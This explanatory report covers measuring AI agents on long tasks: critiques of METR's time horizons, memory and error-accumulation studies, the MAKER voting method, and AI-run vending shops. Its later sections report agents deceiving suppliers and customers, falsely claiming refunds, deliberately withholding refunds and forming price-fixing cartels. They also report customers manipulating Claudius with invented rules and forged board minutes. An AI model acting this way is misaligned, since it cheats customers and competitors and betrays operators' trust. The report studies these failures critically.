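Marcus also objected to the 50 per cent standard, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would soon lose the job. METR uses it because tests locate the middle of the curve most accurately. With 100 tasks, a single faulty one could decide whether a model reaches 99 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon is useful for comparing successive generations of models, but the 80 per cent horizon is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on a model, and even that means failing one task in five.

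Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, went further and argued that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. One of his reasons is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR had admitted. Its first study listed five differences from real work. A program scores every task, so the task can't depend much on judgement. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource carefully. A single mistake rarely has severe consequences, and the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them. Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and that their goals can change along the way.

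Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample of its own peers. This affects every horizon, because the testers' times are the unit of measurement. If slow testers needed ten hours for what others do in five, a model's horizon would look twice as long as it should. Naam reports estimates that a specialist in a task's field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Leaving out failed attempts makes horizons look too short. If two people finish a task in four and five hours and a third gives up after ten, averaging the successes gives four and a half hours, which understates how hard the task was. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

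Data from inside AI companies suggest that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. Naam calculates that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on staff tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for broken tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. The 80 per cent horizons projected from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Even if specialists really are ten times as fast as METR's testers, the projections would still be three or four times as long as the companies' figures. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on employees' real assignments than on METR's original tasks.

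Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. His comparison is strong evidence about what AI can do now. The company data are harder to interpret as a measure of improvement, because researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat while ability rises. METR's fixed tasks avoid that problem, though they are less like ordinary work.

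### Tasks that call for judgement

The November suite addresses some of these criticisms. METR needs tasks that the best models can't do in order to measure those models, and longer tasks are more likely to be beyond them. The open-ended tasks address Witkin's point about automatic scoring. But METR still expresses difficulty in human time, and reliable human times are harder to get for longer tasks, so METR has to rely more on estimates. Paying ten people $100 an hour to spend 40 hours each on one task, for example, would cost $40,000.

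METR chose tasks that require the kind of judgement an AI researcher needs. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program cannot check the answers to either task, so it is hard to train models on such work with automatic rewards.

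The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass the bar without being useful or the rating covers different designs from the ones METR's staff rejected.

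Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them. He thinks researchers need to do much more of this work before they understand the gap. The work will be slow because people have to judge every attempt. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

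## How long-running agents degrade, and a million-step run without error

A time horizon measures how much work a model can finish, but it doesn't show whether the model works worse after ten hours than after one. People's work does get worse over that time, and psychologists have measured by how much.

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

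Lack of sleep has a larger effect. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid reported in *Nature* in 1997 that people who had been awake for 17 hours did as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. After 24 hours, they did as badly as at 0.10 per cent. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who spent six hours or less in bed every night for two weeks became, largely without noticing, as impaired as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep.

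A language model's weights are fixed, so nothing in it wears down in this way. If an operator gave it Mackworth's task as separate requests, one for each movement of the pointer, it should do as well in the second hour as in the first. But an agent works from a growing text, which can get worse while the weights stay the same.

An agent that spends three months organising a conference may fill its context with hundreds of emails about catering and overlook the one that matters. Its summary of the early emails may leave out a speaker's nut allergy. Its note that the opening talk is on Tuesday may be out of date because the venue changed the booking. It may also have added up the deposits wrongly in the first week and relied on the total ever since.

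### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a long text from the effect of past mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that can do the first step but fails later has failed at carrying out the work.

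If Toby Ord's constant-hazard model is applied to steps instead of hours, an AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the run ten times as long.

Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier errors carried forward could not fully explain the fall.

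To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' records of their earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a flawless record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. Models with more than 200 billion weights hardly declined. But when the record contained mistakes, the large models got worse too, and more mistakes in the record led to more new ones. They call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum.

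Training the models to reason before answering helped, but making them bigger did not. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. Their private reasoning showed that they did not look back at those answers. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and some large models that answered without reasoning could not manage more than six.

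Adding up numbers is much simpler than organising a conference, and a reasoning model that ignores its earlier sums may still rely on its earlier conclusions. Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed agents on more realistic tests and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step was the mistake.

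### What agents lose between sessions

An agent that serves someone for months has to store information between sessions. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) introduced AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. They first released it in May 2026 and later added newer models.

A program generates the history of a fictional user, such as a researcher or a project manager, over 50 dated sessions that come to about 122,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The facts that the benchmark tests for loss all appear in the first eight sessions. The program then asks about them at ten checkpoints up to session 50. It knows when the user mentioned each fact, whether the fact has changed since, and which similar facts might cause confusion, so it can distinguish four kinds of ageing:

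- Compression is the loss of facts when the agent writes or rewrites its memory.
- Interference occurs when the right fact is still in memory but similar ones crowd it out. One user gives a library membership number in an early session, and later mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's.
- Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent gives the old version, such as the name of a shared office the user has since left.
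- Maintenance losses follow changes to the system itself, for example when an operator replaces the model that looks after the memory.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and also gave some models the entire history. Four of the arrangements gave these results for facts at session 50:

| How the agent remembers | GPT-4o mini (2024) | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in the context window | 8% | 94% | 97% |
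| Notes that the model manages itself | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Search through stored conversations | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| A summary that the model keeps rewriting | 7% | 2% | 8% |

Crowding in a long context was a severe problem for GPT-4o mini, which had answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly at session 8. It barely affects the newer models, at least for a text of this length, and they are also much better at keeping their own notes.

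Newer models helped far less in the other two arrangements. With search, accuracy fell by 29 to 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 for all three models. The stored conversations still contained every fact, but the search often returned someone else's library number, so even a very good model wouldn't see the passage it needed. The rewritten summary had to stay within a fixed length, so adding each new session meant dropping something else. By session 50, GPT-6 Luna's summary had lost 97 per cent of the facts.

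The same summary kept up well with changes. With it, GPT-6 Luna gave an outdated version of a changed fact only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for MemoryOS, a system that lost none of the facts. The best design therefore depends on whether the agent's work relies more on old details or on recent changes. Even a model with the whole history in view failed on some questions. It could usually name the user's current office, but as the changes accumulated it could hardly ever say how many there had been.

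Replacing an agent's model with a newer one can also damage the agent's memory. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained a summary until session 30, when Haiku 5.5 took over. By session 50, the share of early facts in the summary was 64 percentage points lower than it would have been if the older model had continued. Search-based systems lost almost nothing in such handovers. An employer who upgrades an agent halfway through a project can't assume that the new model will preserve the information the old one recorded.

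These failures are hard to notice, rather like the impairment of Van Dongen's volunteers. As the search-based agents got worse, they seldom said they didn't know and increasingly gave a wrong but plausible value. Their instructions discouraged them from declining to answer, which probably made these wrong answers more common. Zhu and colleagues also turned the questions into requests, such as asking the agent to draft an email to the user's nutritionist without telling it the nutritionist's name. Accuracy fell further, and most of the agents that got it wrong didn't ask the user for the missing fact.

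To find out which part of an agent's memory system needs repair, Zhu and colleagues replaced parts of it with perfect versions. They first gave the agent every relevant item from its own store, as a perfect search would, and then the relevant passages from the original conversations. Suppose an agent answers 60 per cent of questions correctly on its own, 85 per cent with the perfect search and 98 per cent with the original passages. Poor search then accounts for 25 percentage points of the error, poor record-keeping for 13, and poor use of the evidence for 2. Improving the search would help most, and using a stronger model to read the results would help very little. For totals and counts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a running figure and update it with each change, rather than reconstruct it later.

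### Reliability per step

AgingBench asks about facts, but an agent also has to act on them in the right order. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how success falls as a task needs more steps. The study has a single author, Shubhra Mittal, a software engineer at Microsoft AI who published it as an independent researcher in September. It covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four artificial tasks. In the most agent-like task, the model had to follow a hidden chain from one point to the next, using a tool at each point to find out where to go. Four of the stronger models did as follows:

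| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Mittal argues that the success rate follows *r*ᴴ, where *r* is the chance of getting one step right and *H* is the number of steps. This is the constant-hazard model again. It fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, but it fits some rows of the table badly. Qwen2.5 72B completed 87 per cent of eight-step chains, so it should have completed about 76 per cent of sixteen-step ones, but it completed 13 per cent. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about fifteen attempts.

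The study gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses it to project 42 per cent success on eight-step tasks and 24 per cent on hundred-step ones. The formula can't produce these figures, because 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 per cent and to the hundredth is practically zero. The projections are therefore no guide to how today's agents will perform, and the models were also small or old by the time the study came out.

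Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long run to 44 per cent in the last third. Some of this decline may reflect earlier mistakes that the agent never recovered from, rather than something like fatigue. A bookkeeper who writes down the wrong balance on Monday will report wrong balances all week, even if every later addition is correct.

### Fresh contexts and what they need

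Shortening an agent's context helped in one study and hurt in another. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, and their models did better because fewer old mistakes remained in the context. When Mittal tried something similar, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent if the agent had its full history, and by half if the harness shortened it.

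The difference probably lies in what the agents needed. To continue a running sum, a model needs only the latest total, so everything older is clutter. Mittal thinks the agents in the other study lost the reasoning they had been building on. GPT-6 Astra similarly did far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness that threw away its reasoning. A fresh context therefore helps only if it contains everything the next step depends on.

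Asking the model to check its own work was less effective. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn, Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested MAKER, a system that takes the use of fresh contexts to its extreme by starting a new model instance for every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so the 20-disk version takes at least 1,048,575.

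Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had reported earlier in 2025 that the leading reasoning models could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks. Many readers concluded that the models couldn't really reason. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write out the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They received an explicit method for finding each move, and the disk labels were shuffled so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. The failures fitted a pattern of small random errors accumulating rather than a breakdown of reasoning.

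In MAKER, each instance receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The instance replies with one move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next instance. No instance has to keep track of a long history, because the last one receives no more context than the first.

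But even fresh instances make mistakes. If each move has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance of making all 1,048,575 correctly is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. So MAKER runs several instances on each move and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other.

Suppose that *k* is 3 and there is only one possible wrong answer. The votes might come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, which puts the right answer three ahead. If every vote were switched, the sequence would be wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, and the wrong answer would win. The first sequence has three more right votes and three fewer wrong ones than the second, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))³ times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences. With *p* = 0.99, it is 99³, which means the right answer wins 970,299 times for each time it loses.

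For a task of *s* steps, the chance of getting every step right is

*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 1,048,575, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically nil |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically nil |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

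A lead of three votes leaves about one expected error in the whole run, and a lead of four leaves about a hundredth of one. A lead of four takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, because at such high accuracy nearly all the votes agree. Even if each vote were right only 90 per cent of the time, a lead of eight would give a 98 per cent chance of a flawless run. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the higher accuracy a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

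Dividing the task into single steps is essential. If each instance made 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one in 23,000 would get them all right, and voting would need an enormous number of attempts to produce enough correct sequences.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of single moves. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, because voting among its answers cost less than using a more accurate model. The model made roughly one error in a thousand moves, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

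Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could have done the same in seconds. They wanted to show that an unreliable language model can be part of a reliable system, much as error-correcting codes make digital communication reliable over noisy lines.

### When the votes are not independent

The formula assumes that one instance's mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, if errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. But when MAKER accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often than that.

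The error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. In one case, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and went back and forth until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. MAKER therefore discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and generates a new one. This barely changes the average accuracy but prevents many of the shared mistakes.

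It didn't prevent all of them. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step, though the position looked no harder than the ones around it. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, both instances read one stack upside down, mistaking its bottom disk for the top one.

A single step like this can decide the outcome of the whole run. If the right answer gets only 60 per cent of the votes at some step, it wins 84 per cent of the time when a lead of four votes is required. Ten such steps among a million easy ones would reduce the chance of a flawless run to about 16 per cent. If the right answer gets less than half the votes against a single rival, requiring a larger lead makes it less likely to win. An answer with 40 per cent support wins 40 per cent of the time on a single vote but only about 16 per cent of the time with a required lead of four.

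Shared mistakes may also explain why voting helped only a little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running sums. Their voters answered without writing out their reasoning, and all were given the same history, including its errors. MAKER's voters wrote out their reasoning and were given only the current position. Voting may work less well on real tasks than on the puzzle, since copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

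### How much work can be divided this way

Meyerson and colleagues gave every instance the right strategy, so the run tests how well models carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. The method works only if someone can divide the job into small steps and instances usually get each step right. The harness must also detect when two answers are the same. This is easy for moves in a puzzle but harder for prose, since two good opening sentences for a letter may have no words in common. A model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it would add its own errors.

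Some office work nearly meets these conditions. Copying figures from scanned forms, checking invoices against purchase orders, and applying fixed tax rules to large numbers of returns all involve many small steps with definite answers. Such work tires people, and firms have often reduced errors by having two clerks enter the same data and comparing the results. Conventional software can also do much of this work, so a language model is most useful where the inputs are messy, such as handwriting or invoices in a hundred different layouts.

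A conference organiser, by contrast, cannot list the steps in advance, because each reply from a speaker or a venue changes what has to happen next. Many decisions have no single right answer. Handing the work from one instance to the next is also difficult, because a complete account of the conference might fill a book, whereas a position in the 20-disk puzzle fits on one line. An agent that shortens the account has to guess which facts will matter later, as AgingBench's agents did with their summaries.

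Real jobs are more forgiving than the puzzle in one respect. A single wrong move in the puzzle would have counted as failure, but an organiser who books the wrong room can usually change the booking. Agents can also vote on an email before sending it, but they can't unsend it if the majority was wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let the agents divide up the work themselves. In preliminary trials on multiplication, some instances proposed ways to split a problem into simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the simpler problems. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got six-digit ones right about 95 per cent of the time. Multiplication still has one correct answer, so these trials don't show whether the method would work for a job like organising the conference.

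## Shops run by AI agents for weeks and months

Running a small shop resembles organising a conference, because the manager can't list all the steps in advance, but a shop's bank balance shows how well the manager is doing. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of simulated and real shops since early 2025.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first of these tests. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It researches products, emails wholesalers, places orders and tracks its money. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to do physical jobs such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, product variety, weather and day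 of the week.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs take five to ten hours of real time and use about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has a notepad and two databases for storing information for longer.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and added up its cash and the value of its unsold stock after each run. They also had one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, do the same job for five hours.

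| Manager | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the session) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, Sonnet earned far more than the person, but it sold nothing in its worst run. The person made only one attempt, which can't show how much people's results vary. They thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they tried.

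Most of the failures began when an agent read the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email and told its helper to stock the machine on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but many agents looked for a bigger problem. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. One o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages typing the names of its tools instead of calling them. Some agents recovered, including a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had given up but eventually noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

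Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their memory filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. That number depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Without it, the correlation is 0.81, although this may only mean that models which did less each day reached both points later. The long gaps between the two days are better evidence that full memory did not trigger the breakdowns. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. The agents more likely broke down because they kept rereading their own mistaken conclusions, much as the models in the running-sum experiment made more errors when their record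 contained errors.

### Results over a simulated year

Andon Labs released a harder version later in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs its machine for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. It is scored only on its final bank balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the agent can see 69,000 tokens at a time.

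Scores have risen quickly. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,018, beating Gemini 3 Pro's record of $5,478. Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed. That is about 22 times the starting money. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. Opus 5 made less than a fifth of that.

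An agent that lasts the year but earns a fifth of the possible profit probably has more trouble with business decisions than with stamina, though the bank balance alone can't confirm this. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, argues generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It measures performance at individual sites and tracks changes over time.

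### Claude's shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the idea with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on Slack, the chat service the company used. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

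Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it was a poor shopkeeper in most other ways. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Those sales caused the sharpest fall in the value of the business.

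Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. With that discount, a shop has to price an item a third above cost just to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

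On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes later recorded an imaginary meeting with security, where someone told it that it was all an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

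### Better tools and an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a much more successful business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also told it to research the price and delivery time before answering any request for a new product. Claudius began quoting higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic. The shop now rarely had a week in which it lost money, and it expanded to New York and London.

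Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots.

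A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, was more useful because its job was clearly separate. It even sold some tungsten cubes at a profit.

The agents still showed poor judgement in unusual situations. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that such contracts had been illegal in the United States since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new boss, an employee convinced Claudius that the employee's whole department had voted for one option, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected chief executive.

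The model, the tools, the instructions and the management all changed during the second phase, so we can't tell from the report how much each contributed to the results. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the figures even if Claudius had become no harder to persuade.

### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The customers there had not lost interest, and they gave the agent a harder test. The reporter Joanna Stern stocked the machine and described the trial in an article that To Vima republished.

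The first version of Claudius, based on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius in an exchange of more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them away. Claudius had started with $1,000, according to Futurism, and by this point it was more than $1,000 in debt.

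After a week Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and put Seymour Cash in charge, and for a while the agents refused to lower prices. Long then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who resisted at first but then accepted it, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window filled up. We can't tell from the trial whether this is right, because more people were trying to trick the agent as the window filled. Employees in the quieter San Francisco office had been getting discounts from it for months, which suggests that it was easy to persuade even without a full window. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use.

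### Shops that opened in 2026

Andon Labs had meanwhile installed machines at other companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their number at seven and their sales at more than $14,000. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the employees greeting customers and restocking the shelves while Luna handled prices and suppliers.

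Luna made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large orders the shop didn't need, the best-known being for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Early reports put the shop's revenue at only $2,000. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Backlund said Luna could do each basic task but might lack some strategic ability needed to make money.

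The company's café in Stockholm also struggled. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a Gemini model lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs switched to a GPT model. Distill Intelligence credits Mona, the café's agent, with sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, but that figure doesn't subtract costs, and Mona accepted a loss on one event to gain publicity.

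### Decline, bad judgement and persuasion

Some of these failures look like fatigue. In the first Vending-Bench, agents that had sold goods for weeks stopped, and all the models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. The all-night exchanges between Claudius and Cash also developed over many hours. Claudius's confusion about being human is harder to classify. It happened during a long assignment, but Claudius recovered and carried on, whereas a tiring worker would have got steadily worse.

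The agents showed bad judgement from the start. Fatigue doesn't explain misreading a delivery date in the first fortnight or turning down $100 for a $15 product. A fresh instance wouldn't help, because it would have the same weights and habits. Better information and compulsory checks helped a great deal in Anthropic's office, much as they help inexperienced human staff.

The discounts, the forged minutes and the Soviet vending machine were cases of subversion. Anthropic suspects that Claudius tried to be nice to customers, as a friend would, because it was trained to be helpful. A supervisor with the same weights helped little, since the forged minutes fooled both agents. Ordinary software that the agent cannot overrule would be a more dependable defence. For example, a checkout could reject every price below cost, however convincing the customer's paperwork is. But someone has to foresee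 the trick and write the rule.

### Price-fixing and deception in simulated markets

Stronger models are better at protecting their profits, but some have done so dishonestly. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World. When they agreed, it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also got a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it was an exclusive customer ordering more than 500 units a month, when it was also buying from others. In the solo test it told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't.

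Later results vary by model. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer price cartels, no deception of the earlier kind, and lower profits. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also lied to a supplier about a competing quote. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it under the name of market stabilisation.

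In July, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Breaking a price agreement deceives competitors, but it can leave customers better off.

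Opus 5's treatment of refunds had no such benefit. It refunded customers $8.54 over six runs, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Withholding refunds was not necessary to win, since Sol paid $655 in refunds and still came first, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, yet later proposed similar arrangements. According to TechFeed, Anthropic described Opus 5 the day after the contest as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

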